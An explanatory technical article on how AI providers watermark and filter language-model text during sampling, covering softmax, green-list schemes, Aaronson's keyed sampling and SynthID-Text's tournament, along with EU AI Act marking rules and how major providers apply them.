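# Watermarking and filtering language model text at the moment of sampling

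## Where can a provider intervene between a model's scores and the word it writes?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Separate, much simpler software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The company that runs the model controls this second step and can use it to watermark or filter the text. To watermark text, the company can tie the random draws to a secret key, so that anyone with the key can later test a passage for a statistical trace. To filter text, it can change or interrupt the draws so that unwanted material does not appear.

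In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an early method of watermarking text during sampling. Google announced this kind of watermarking for its Gemini assistant in 2024. Since August 2026, European law has required providers of generative AI to mark the text their systems generate.

### One step of generation

The sentence "The weather today was cold and…" could well continue with "grey" or "overcast", and hardly with "sugary". The example comes from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), in which the company behind Claude explains its own mark. Suppose that the vocabulary held only those three words and "windy" (a real one holds tens of thousands of tokens or more), and that the model gave "grey" a score of 4.0, "overcast" 3.5, "windy" 2.0 and "sugary" −2.0. These invented numbers stand for the raw scores, or logits. Logits can take any value, positive or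 negative, so the sampling software has to convert them before it can draw. It does so with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. With $T = 1$, "grey" contributes 54.6 to a total of 95.2, so its probability is 57.3%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four would change nothing. The logit for "grey" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "overcast", which makes "grey" about 1.65 times as likely, whatever the other logits are. The four probabilities form the next-token distribution.

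Temperature widens or narrows the gaps between the model's scores. At $T = 0.5$ every gap doubles, which makes the top token more likely. At $T = 2$ every gap halves, and even "sugary" has a 2.3% chance of being chosen. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of choosing the top token approaches 100%.

Most serving software can also remove the least likely tokens, which in a real vocabulary include a lot of nonsense. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$, it keeps "grey" and "overcast", which together make 92.1%, and with $p = 0.95$ it also keeps "windy". Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

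The software then draws the next token at random. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that "grey" covers the stretch up to 0.573, "overcast" covers the stretch from there to 0.921, and so on. A random number generator returns a number between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token whose stretch contains that number. A draw of 0.70 gives "overcast". The software appends the token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next one. A reply of 400 tokens takes 400 such rounds, and a change at one step can alter everything after it because each draw feeds into the next round.

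How much real choice a step offers is a quantity that one can compute. It is the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, four equally likely tokens have two bits, and a certain outcome has none. For the weather sentence the settings give the following:

| | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-k with k = 2 |
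|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 4.0 | 57.3% | 72.1% | 45.5% | 62.2% |
| overcast | 3.5 | 34.8% | 26.5% | 35.5% | 37.8% |
| windy | 2.0 | 7.8% | 1.3% | 16.7% | 0 |
| sugary | −2.0 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2.3% | 0 |
| Entropy (bits) | | 1.29 | 0.93 | 1.60 | 0.96 |

Anthropic contrasts this kind of sentence with "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where only "Mathematica" is right. If that word has a probability of 99% and three rivals have 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.1%, the entropy is 0.09 bits, about a fourteenth of the weather sentence's entropy at $T = 1$. A watermark depends on this entropy. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a watermark from Meta, gives a lower bound on the signal's average strength that rises in proportion to the entropy of the text. Watermarks therefore work well in essays but poorly in arithmetic, recited poems and most code.

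### Five points of intervention

A provider can intervene first at the logits, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Adding 1.0 to the logit of "overcast" raises its probability from 34.8% to 59.2% and lowers that of "grey" to 35.9%. Adding the same amount to the logit of a 0.6% rival of "Mathematica" raises the rival only to 1.6%, so a moderate increase rarely displaces a word that has to be right. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that one family of watermarks raises the logits of a "green" part of the vocabulary, which the key selects anew at each step. Filters can also add to the logits, with a second model supplying the amounts.

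Forbidding a token is the extreme case. The software sets the token's logit to minus infinity, so softmax gives it a probability of exactly zero and spreads its former share over the remaining tokens. If the software forbids "grey", "overcast" rises to 81.5% and "windy" to 18.2%, and the sentence is still fine. But if it forbids "Mathematica", only the three wrong titles remain, at 60%, 30% and 10%. A ban doesn't supply a good replacement, so it does the most damage at steps with no good alternative, which are also the steps where a watermark can least influence the choice of token.

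A provider can also leave the probabilities alone and replace the source of randomness. The number between 0 and 1 comes from a calculation on the secret key and the last few tokens instead of from an ordinary random number generator. To anyone without the key the numbers look random, and "grey" still comes up in about 57% of such cases over many keys. Somebody with the key can redo the calculation and check whether the text follows it. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice, where the game plays the same but an observer who knows pi can recognise the digits afterwards. Aaronson's proposal works this way, and so does SynthID-Text, which Google developed and Anthropic adopted. SynthID-Text has an adjustable strength, though, and Nemecek and colleagues note that in one of its configurations it shifts the probabilities and behaves more like the green-list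 family.

A provider can also draw, test the result, and draw again if it fails. For a single token, this is equivalent to a ban, since redrawing until an allowed token turns up gives the same probabilities as forbidding the others. The method is worthwhile when the test applies to a longer stretch, such as a sentence, because nobody can list all the bad sentences in advance. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues use repeated draws in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* to embed a cryptographic signature that anyone can check without a secret. Redrawing takes more computing time. The provider generates two drafts on average if half of them pass the test, and a hundred if one in a hundred passes. Sander and colleagues dismiss WaterMax, a watermark that needs several generations per query, as impractical for production for this reason.

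Finally, the provider can stop the answer partway through. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless, scores the reply as it is generated, and the software ends generation when the score crosses a threshold. This method works only as a filter, since it controls whether sampling continues but doesn't change any individual draw.

None of the five requires retraining, because training sets the weights that produce the logits, and all five act on the logits or later. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's report on its own watermark, said in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, that the method changes only the sampling logic and is independent of pretraining. Li added that Chinese differs enough from English in vocabulary and statistics that settings tuned on English do not carry over, so a provider still has to calibrate them. Because no retraining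 is needed, a provider can change a key overnight or turn the watermark on for one customer and off for another, but anybody who runs a copy of the weights on their own machine can just as easily leave the step out.

### What a watermark is not

A file can carry a record of its origin, usually in C2PA, an open standard also used by camera makers. A program attaches this cryptographically signed record to the file's metadata. The record can hold much more than a watermark can, including who signed it and how the content was made, but it is easily lost. OpenAI acknowledges in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) that uploads, screenshots and format changes can all remove it. Text is the worst case because people copy it from a chat window and paste it elsewhere, without a file to hold the record. A watermark consists of the word choices, so it is copied along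 with the text. It adds no invisible characters. People found such characters in ChatGPT's output in 2025, but OpenAI said they were a byproduct of training, according to Nemecek and colleagues.

Commercial AI detectors such as Pangram work without any key. They look for habits of phrasing, and Anthropic mentions two that are common in AI prose generally: the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly". In principle, they can flag text from any company's model, including models without a watermark. But people may write that way too, so style does not prove origin. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) warns that such classifiers often do well only on particular tasks and can mislabel text elsewhere. A watermark test checks only whether the tokens fit one provider's key better than chance would allow. A positive result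 suggests that the provider's model took part in the writing, perhaps only as translator or heavy editor. If the result is negative, a human did not necessarily write the text, because it may have come from another company's model or an unmarked older one.

### The European rules and the systems now in use

Until 2026 a company marked its text only if it saw an advantage in doing so. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, recounts that the European Parliament adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026. Under this law, providers of systems already on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act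 Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Material that was already available before 2 August needs no retroactive mark, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

The Act does not specify how a provider should mark text, so the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, on 10 June 2026. Its first section covers providers, who must mark and detect content. Its second covers organisations that use AI systems and must label deepfakes and certain published texts. Under the Code, watermarking is one accepted technique, and signatories commit to offering detection. The Code also makes some allowance for very short texts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired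 the drafting, described a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words, which the drafters had discussed with the major providers. A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by Article 50 and must demonstrate compliance another way.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission counted 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for users, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the section for providers, but their practices differ a good deal.

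Google has marked text the longest. Google DeepMind announced on 14 May 2024 that SynthID would cover text in the Gemini app and website, two years before any law required it. The evidence is thinner for text that developers get through Gemini's programming interface (API). It consists of one reply in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*. The reply retracted an earlier answer and confirmed that text from the API, Google AI Studio and the coding tool Antigravity carries the mark.

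Anthropic marks text by default worldwide, in its own apps, through its API and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and users cannot turn the mark off. The policy began with models launched on or after 2 August 2026, and Anthropic has since extended it to older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models, going back to Claude Opus 3. Text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. Anthropic gives no reason, but the cause probably lies in the software that serves those models, because the lower entropy left by a low temperature or tight truncation, shown in the table above, would weaken the mark in newer models too.

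The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka asked at the time why Anthropic would apply the watermark worldwide when the law is European, since a technique that needs no retraining could in principle apply only to EU users. Anthropic says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. A reader suggested to Raschka that there was also a legal reason, because the Act can apply to a provider whose output ends up in the EU.

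OpenAI took a regional approach, announcing its own method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex on all plans, with the rollout to follow "over the coming weeks". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that API customers in any country can turn the mark on for selected models, but that it is off by default. A business in Brazil that builds on an OpenAI model therefore produces unmarked text by default, whereas one that builds on a current Claude model produces marked text.

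Meta's contribution so far is a method called TextSeal. Its researchers published it with the code in May 2026, so other developers can build the watermark into their own sampling software.

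## How does favouring some tokens over others mark a text?

If a provider raises the logits of certain tokens at every step, those tokens appear more often than they otherwise would, and anyone who knows which tokens were favoured can count them afterwards. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) built a watermark on this idea in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, and many later schemes are based on it. They called the favoured tokens the green list and the rest the red list.

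### Marking one token

The software first calculates a number from the secret key and the last few tokens, called the watermark's context window. This number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list containing a fraction γ of the tokens and a red list containing the rest. The software then adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and draws a token as usual.

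If the key puts "overcast" and "sugary" on the green list in the weather sentence, a bonus of δ = 2 raises the probability of "overcast" from 34.8% to 79.5%, but that of "sugary" only to 0.3%. "Grey" might get the bonus instead if the preceding words or the key were different.

The effect of the bias on a step depends on δ and on M, the total probability that the unmodified model gives to the green tokens. Adding δ to a logit multiplies its exponential by $e^\delta$, so the new probability of drawing a green token is

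$$M' = \frac{M e^{\delta}}{1 - M + M e^{\delta}}.$$

For δ = 2, $e^\delta$ is about 7.39. If the green tokens start with half the probability, the bias raises their share to M′ = 3.69/4.19, or 0.88. If they start with 1%, M′ is only 0.07. For example, suppose the model gives "Obama" a 99% probability after "Barack". If "Obama" is red, the model still writes it 93 times in 100. If "Obama" is green, the bias only raises the green probability from 0.99 to 0.999. Whether such a nearly certain token comes out green or red therefore depends mostly on the random split, much as it would in unmarked text. When M is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.99, the bias lifts the average chance of a green token from 50% to 53.4%. A text made entirely of such tokens would have to be about 125 times as long to give the same evidence as one where M is always 0.5.

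Kirchenbauer and colleagues also considered banning red tokens, which makes the mark very easy to find but prevents the model from writing "Obama" whenever that token is red.

Real text mixes free and forced choices. If M were 0.5 at every step, 176 of 200 tokens would be green at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. With OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted 159.5 on average in 2023. They also proved a lower bound, which multiplies the 176 by a quantity they call spike entropy:

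$$S = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{1 + m\,p_i}$$

Here m depends on γ and δ and is 0.76 at these settings. When a single token has all the probability, S is 0.57 and the bound drops to 100, the number expected by chance. The paper's texts, which continued news articles, had an average S of 0.807, which gives a bound of 142.

### Finding the mark by counting

The detector doesn't need the model. It splits the text into tokens, rebuilds the green list for each position and counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens. Text written without the key should contain about γT of them, and the z-score expresses the excess in standard deviations:

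$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

An unmarked text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25 has 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6.12. If the detector counts 90, z is 40/6.12, or about 6.5. By the normal curve, an unmarked text would score that high about 3 times in 100 billion. The binomial distribution, which describes such counts more exactly, gives about 7 in 10 billion.

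The binomial test is exact only if each token's colour is independent of the others', and a green list of fixed size makes the colours slightly dependent. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* that the resulting error has almost no practical effect when the vocabulary is much larger than the text is long. Ceppi and Sanchez (2026), in *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, remove the error with software that makes a separate keyed coin flip for each token, with probability γ of green, instead of shuffling the vocabulary at each step. This leaves the z-test unchanged and adds less than 1% to generation time.

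In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the detection threshold at z = 4, which gives a theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. In the example above, a text would need 75 green tokens to pass this threshold. On 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B with γ = 0.25, the detector found 99.4% of marked texts at δ = 2 and 72.9% at δ = 1. No run produced more than one false positive, but each had only about 500 texts, far too few to check a rate of 3 in 100,000.

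Repetition can distort the theoretical false positive rate more than the shape of the curve does. If the key makes "Obama" green after "Barack", a human-written biography of Obama gains a green token every time it uses the full name. Counting each distinct sequence only once corrects for this. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) tested this correction in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* at a false positive rate of 0.1%, for which the theoretical threshold is 3.09. Without the correction, the threshold needed to achieve that rate stayed above 3.09 even for long texts. The correction brought it close to 3.09, except for very short texts, which still needed a threshold closer to 4.

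The detector also has to split the text into tokens exactly as the generating model did. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) shows that the word "watermark" is one token for Qwen2.5, two for OPT and three for TinyLlama. A detector with the wrong tokenizer (the software that splits the text) rebuilds the wrong lists and loses most of the signal. ByteMark therefore gives keyed scores to the bytes of the text and raises the logits of tokens whose bytes score well. One detector can then check text from every provider that shares the key.

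### How many earlier tokens to use

With a context window of one token, every occurrence of "and" produces the same green list for the next word. An outsider can collect many words that follow "and" to see which are suspiciously common. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that tabulating every list by brute force takes about $|V|^{1+h}$ tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size and h the length of the window. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens at h = 1 and 125 trillion at h = 2. But an attacker can do damage with much less than the full table, as a later section explains.

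A long window makes the watermark easier to damage by editing. At h = 5, changing one token changes the lists for the next five positions, and at γ = 0.5 about 2.5 more tokens turn red. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended h = 2 or 3 for the simple scheme. They also proposed a rule under which a token's colour depends on the token itself and on one earlier token, selected from the window using the key. A change to one of the h earlier tokens then affects a given position with probability only 1/h.

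A short window also makes the text less varied, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in the follow-up study, because it repeatedly favours the same word pairs. A version of the cleverer rule with a window of four produced text as varied as the simple one-token scheme did, and its watermark survived paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 better.

### One green list for everything

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, instead used no context. The key splits the vocabulary once, and the same green list applies at every position. Editing a word then changes only that word's contribution to the count, and reordering the sentences does not change the count. They proved that η edits to a text of n tokens lower z by at most roughly $(1+\gamma/2)\,\eta/\sqrt{n}$. For 20 edits to a 200-token text at γ = 0.5, the drop is at most about 1.8, so a text that started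 at 8.4 would still score at least about 6.6. This guarantee is twice as strong as the one they derived for the 2023 scheme with a one-token window. After ChatGPT paraphrased marked continuations of Wikipedia passages from LLaMA-7B, their detector still found 86.6% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 56.5% for the older scheme.

The list is harder to keep secret because there is only one, and every marked text reveals more of it. Zhao and colleagues accept this, arguing that robustness matters more in practice and that a provider can change the list from time to time.

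A fixed list also makes the false positive rate harder to control. If "the" is green, it raises the green count of every English text. Suppose "the" makes up 12 of 200 tokens and no other token repeats. The variance of the green count over random lists is then about two thirds higher than the z-test assumes. Zhao and colleagues' bound on false positives therefore depends on how often a text repeats its tokens, and they suggest a threshold of z = 6. Counting "the" only once would help, but would also discard much of the evidence that a fixed list provides.

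### What the bias costs

Researchers usually measure the damage to the text by perplexity. A second model reads the text and assigns a probability to each token, and perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p. A perplexity of 5 means that the judging model was as unsure as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens at each position. Ceppi and Sanchez generated text with Qwen3-8B and had a larger Qwen model judge it. Unmarked text had a perplexity of about 5.4. For the original shuffled lists with a one-token window, they measured:

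| δ | Average z, γ = 0.25 | Rise in perplexity, γ = 0.25 | Average z, γ = 0.5 | Rise in perplexity, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 1.34 | 5.8 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 6.91 | 10.3 | 4.01 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 6.63 |

Ceppi and Sanchez call the effect at δ = 2 negligible, but a rise of 18% to 25% seems too large for that description. Raising δ from 5 to 10 is clearly not worthwhile, because nearly every token that could turn green has already done so at 5.

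Perplexity is a poor measure of quality, though, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so has low perplexity. Ceppi and Sanchez found that, at δ = 10, one way of hashing the context gave lower perplexity than another but also much more repetitive text. *Look It Up* (2026) reports perplexity only because it is customary in watermarking papers. In its scheme, which hides a message of several bits in the text, the bias raised median perplexity from 4.22 to 9.58.

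One alternative is to ask a model which of two answers is better. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compares a marked and an unmarked answer twice, with their positions swapped the second time, and a win counts only if it picks the same answer both times. The score is the difference between the number of marked and unmarked wins, divided by the number of pairs.

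Human ratings and question-answering tests suggest that watermarking does little harm to quality, but the early tests were weak. Zhao and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 marked and 100 unmarked texts from LLaMA-7B on a five-point scale. The marked texts averaged 3.665 and the unmarked ones 3.660, but a sample of that size could easily miss a drop of a tenth of a point. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put 1,000 trivia questions to a Llama 2 chat model, which got 52.3% right without a watermark and 51.7% with the simple one. But the answers were so short, and left the model so little choice of words, that the average z-score was only 0.5. The watermark was barely present, which partly explains why it did little harm.

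### Choosing the settings by calculation

Theorists prefer to measure how far the watermark moves the next-token distribution itself. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where p holds the original probabilities and q the watermarked ones. It is zero if they are the same. For δ = 2 and M equal to γ, it is 0.33 at γ = 0.5 and 0.47 at γ = 0.25.

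Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, use this measure instead of trial and error to choose γ and δ. The provider sets a limit on the divergence, works out the δ that just reaches that limit for each γ, and picks the pair with the highest predicted detection rate. For detection rates of 80% and above, they find that a larger green list is better. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) had found that a green list of only 10% of the vocabulary was among the best.

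The two results use different measures. The 2023 comparison looked at the average z-score against perplexity, and a small list gives a higher average z at the same divergence. But a small list also makes the green count vary more from text to text, so more marked texts can fall below the threshold. For a provider that wants to catch nearly all its marked text, that spread matters more than the average.

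The calculation assumes that M is close to γ at every step, which is wrong for forced tokens, as the "Obama" example shows. Wang and colleagues report that a straight line through the origin fits the predicted and measured shares of green tokens very well. That only shows that the two are proportional, and most of their models were tiny, such as GPT-2 and OPT-125M.

### How hard a model is to mark

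Deng, Seif and Xie (2026), in *Watermarkability*, deal with the variation in M directly. They fix the green probability that a step should reach, τ, and let the bias vary. The smallest bias that gets there is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - \ln\frac{M}{1-M},$$

or zero if M is already high enough. This also gives the smallest possible divergence, because adding the same amount to every green logit keeps the green tokens in their original proportions to one another, and the red tokens too. The divergence comes to

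$$\tau \ln\frac{\tau}{M} + (1-\tau)\ln\frac{1-\tau}{1-M}.$$

Reaching τ = 0.88 from M = 0.5 requires a bias of 2 and a divergence of 0.33. Reaching it from M = 0.01 requires a bias of 6.6 and a divergence of 3.7, which is about eleven times as large. Deng and colleagues call this least divergence, averaged over many contexts and green lists, the watermarkability cost of a model under a given scheme. A model with a low watermarkability cost is easy to mark.

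Deng and colleagues computed the cost for OPT-125M and the much newer Qwen3-8B under six schemes, with τ = 0.99. For a keyed list covering half the vocabulary, it was 0.94 for OPT and 2.46 for Qwen. If M were always 0.5, it would be 0.64. Qwen's figure is probably higher because a stronger model is more often sure of the next word, so a random half of the vocabulary tends to hold either nearly all of the probability or nearly none. When they then generated text with a bias of 20, which comes close to banning red tokens, this scheme multiplied OPT's perplexity by 1.9 and Qwen's by 4.9. The same δ therefore affects different models differently, and a setting tuned on a small model in 2023 is a poor guide for a current one.

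Over all twelve combinations of model and scheme, the loss in quality correlated with the rise in log perplexity at 0.93. Part of that correlation comes from the gap between the two models. Within OPT the correlation was 0.74, and within Qwen it was 0.96. One OPT result again shows the weakness of perplexity as a measure. Under a fixed green list, the heavily biased text had a lower perplexity than the unmarked text.

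Deng and colleagues also tried to reduce the loss of text quality by training a small add-on that moves probability towards suitable green tokens before the software adds the remaining bias. Compared with the fixed bias of 20, this cut perplexity by an average of 46% on OPT but only 5% on Qwen, where two of the six schemes got worse. For a current model, that is a small gain in exchange for losing one of the main advantages of watermarking at sampling time, which is that it needs no training.

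### The green list as the solution to an optimisation problem

Kirchenbauer and colleagues presented the constant bias as a practical design. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, show that it is also the best possible one for a particular goal. In their framework, the key gives every token a score $g_i$, which for a green list is 1 for green and 0 for red. The software should choose the distribution q that makes the expected score as high as possible while paying a penalty for moving away from p:

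$$\max_q \; \sum_i q_i g_i - \frac{1}{\delta}\, D(q\,\|\,p)$$

The solution is $q_i \propto p_i e^{\delta g_i}$, which is equivalent to adding δ to the logit of each green token. No other rule gives green tokens more probability at a given step for the same KL divergence. A larger δ means a smaller penalty on distortion, so the software can move further from the model's own probabilities.

Other penalties lead to other watermarks. Using the χ² distance gives one layer of SynthID-Text. If the limit applies only to the average over all keys, and the scores follow a suitable distribution, the result is Aaronson's scheme, which leaves the average probabilities unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the theory on 200-token answers from Llama 3.1 8B to 1,000 questions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the green list gave the best detection rate for a given KL divergence, as expected. When they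 measured quality by perplexity instead, a new scheme, which they derived by limiting average perplexity, did better. It also beat SynthID-Text and Aaronson's scheme on benchmark accuracy, so its advantage didn't come only from optimising for perplexity. The optimisation assumes a fixed detector and works one token at a time, so a scheme that designs the detector and the sampling together could do better.

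The framework also shows that some schemes make a model's answers less varied, which perplexity does not measure. Gloaguen and colleagues set every scheme to a detection rate of 95%, drew 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, and measured how much the answers overlapped. Schemes that limit the distortion only on average had the best perplexity but gave very similar answers to the same prompt. In Aaronson's scheme, the same key and prompt always produce the same text. The green list keeps some randomness in every draw, so its answers vary more, but their perplexity is higher.

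## How can text be marked without changing the model's probabilities?

Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal uses a secret key to select each token without changing the model's probabilities, whereas a green list changes them. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson explains that nearly every answer is one sample from a huge number of possible answers that are about equally good, so a key can influence which one is selected without an ordinary user noticing.

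### Aaronson's rule

At each step, the software feeds the key, the context window and a candidate token $v$ into a keyed function, which returns a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. It does this for every candidate. The same inputs always give the same number, but to anyone without the key the numbers look uniformly random. The software then emits the token with the largest value of

$$R_v^{1/p_v},$$

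where $p_v$ is the token's probability after temperature and truncation.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the function returns $R$ values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. The software compares $0.6^2 = 0.36$, $0.9^{3.33} = 0.70$ and $0.4^5 = 0.01$, and emits the second token, although the first is more likely. Less likely tokens have larger exponents, which reduce their values more, so the third token would have needed an $R$ above 0.93 to be chosen.

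These handicaps are exactly the right size. For any $x$ between 0 and 1, the chance that a rival $u$ stays below $x$ is the chance that $R_u$ is below $x^{p_u}$, which is simply $x^{p_u}$. The rivals' probabilities add up to $1 - p_v$, so the chance that all of them stay below $x$ is $x^{1-p_v}$. The value for $v$ itself has the density $p_v x^{p_v - 1}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over all $x$ gives

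$$P(v \text{ wins}) = \int_0^1 p_v x^{p_v-1}\, x^{1-p_v}\, dx = \int_0^1 p_v\, dx = p_v.$$

Over many keys, the three tokens in the example therefore win 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule as a race. Each token runs a lane of length $-\ln R_v$ at speed $p_v$, and the first to finish becomes the next token. In the example, the lanes are 0.51, 0.11 and 0.92 long, and the finishing times are 1.02, 0.35 and 4.58. Comparing these times in software is more reliable than comparing the powers, because $R^{1/p}$ for a very unlikely token can be too small for a computer to represent. The method's usual name, Gumbel-max sampling, comes from a third version, in which the software computes $-\ln(-\ln R_v)$ for each token, adds $\ln p_v$ and picks the token with the largest sum. The values $-\ln(-\ln R_v)$ follow a bell-like curve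 called the Gumbel distribution.

The mark is the tendency of emitted tokens to have high values of $R$. In unmarked text, $R$ averages 0.5. When a token of probability $p$ wins under the rule, its $R$ averages $1/(1+p)$, which follows from a result that Sander and colleagues restate in the original TextSeal paper. The averages for the three tokens are 0.67, 0.77 and 0.83, or 0.73 overall. A token with a probability of 99% averages only 0.503 when it wins, so it adds almost nothing to the mark.

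A simpler sampler would divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, with lengths equal to the model's probabilities, and use one keyed number per step to pick the token whose segment contains it. This also preserves the model's probabilities, but a detector without those probabilities can't compute where each segment begins and ends. With a separate number for every token, the detector only has to look up the $R$ of the token in the text. The two samplers give the same probabilities but often emit different tokens for a given key, although the TextSeal paper calls them equivalent.

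### A fixed list of numbers

In 2023, Rohith Kuditipudi and three colleagues at Stanford introduced a scheme that takes its random values from a fixed sequence. As *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) explains, this sequence is the key, and the software cycles through it instead of computing new values from the last few tokens. If someone replaces a word, the values for the following positions stay the same. Inserting or deleting a word shifts the rest of the text relative to the sequence, so the detector has to search for the best alignment.

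Anthropic's comparison with Monopoly and the digits of pi fits this scheme better than it fits Claude's, where the numbers depend on the preceding words.

The detector measures how well a text fits the list, then how well it fits other lists drawn at random. The share of random lists that fit at least as well is the p-value, which estimates how often unmarked text would score as high. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) includes a detector that runs in a web browser on marked text from LLaMA-7B. It compares the text with only 100 random lists, too few to distinguish a match that would occur by chance 1% of the time from a much rarer one.

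The list also limits how many different answers a model can give to a prompt. If the list has 256 entries and each answer starts at a random entry, the model can give at most 256 different answers. The systems that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have built all compute their values from the context window instead.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that Google and Anthropic use. The software draws several candidate tokens at random from the model's distribution, then uses a keyed function $g$ to select one.

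The simplest tournament has one match between two candidates. *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* uses a sentence about a favourite fruit, which can end in mango, banana, coconut or papaya. The two candidates may be the same fruit. The function hashes each candidate with the last four tokens and the key, and $g$ is 1 if the result is even and 0 if it is odd. The candidate with the higher $g$ wins, and a coin flip settles a tie.

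If each fruit has a probability of 25% and only mango has $g = 1$, mango wins whenever at least one of the two draws is mango, which happens 43.75% of the time. If mango is the only fruit with $g = 0$, it wins only when both draws are mango, which happens 6.25% of the time. These two probabilities again average 25%.

For any probabilities and any pattern of zeros and ones, one match changes the probability of token $x$ to

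$$p'(x) = p(x)\Big(1 + g(x) - \sum_y p(y)\,g(y)\Big).$$

The sum, $Q$, is the total probability of the tokens with $g = 1$. The match multiplies the probability of each token with $g = 1$ by $2 - Q$, and of each token with $g = 0$ by $1 - Q$. Swapping all the zeros and ones changes these factors to $Q$ and $1 + Q$ respectively, so each token's two factors average to 1. A random key is equally likely to produce a pattern or its opposite, so the match leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average.

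A single match leaves only a weak trace, so the software plays several layers, each with its own $g$. Two layers need four candidates, who play two matches and then a final, and three layers need eight. Thirty layers would need about a billion candidates, but the software does not have to draw them. It can apply the formula once per layer to the whole distribution and draw a single token at the end. With the three tokens from before, and values of $g$ that a key might produce, the distribution changes like this:

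| | Values of g | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's distribution | | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1.49 |
| After layer 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 35.0% | 51.0% | 14.0% | 1.42 |
| After layer 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 39.9% | 58.1% | 2.0% | 1.10 |
| After layer 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 63.9% | 34.9% | 1.2% | 1.02 |

Each layer adds evidence for the detector and, on average, leaves less randomness in the choice of token, so the number of layers sets the strength of the mark. Unlike Aaronson's rule, the tournament ends in a real random draw, which means token 2 could still win after the third layer.

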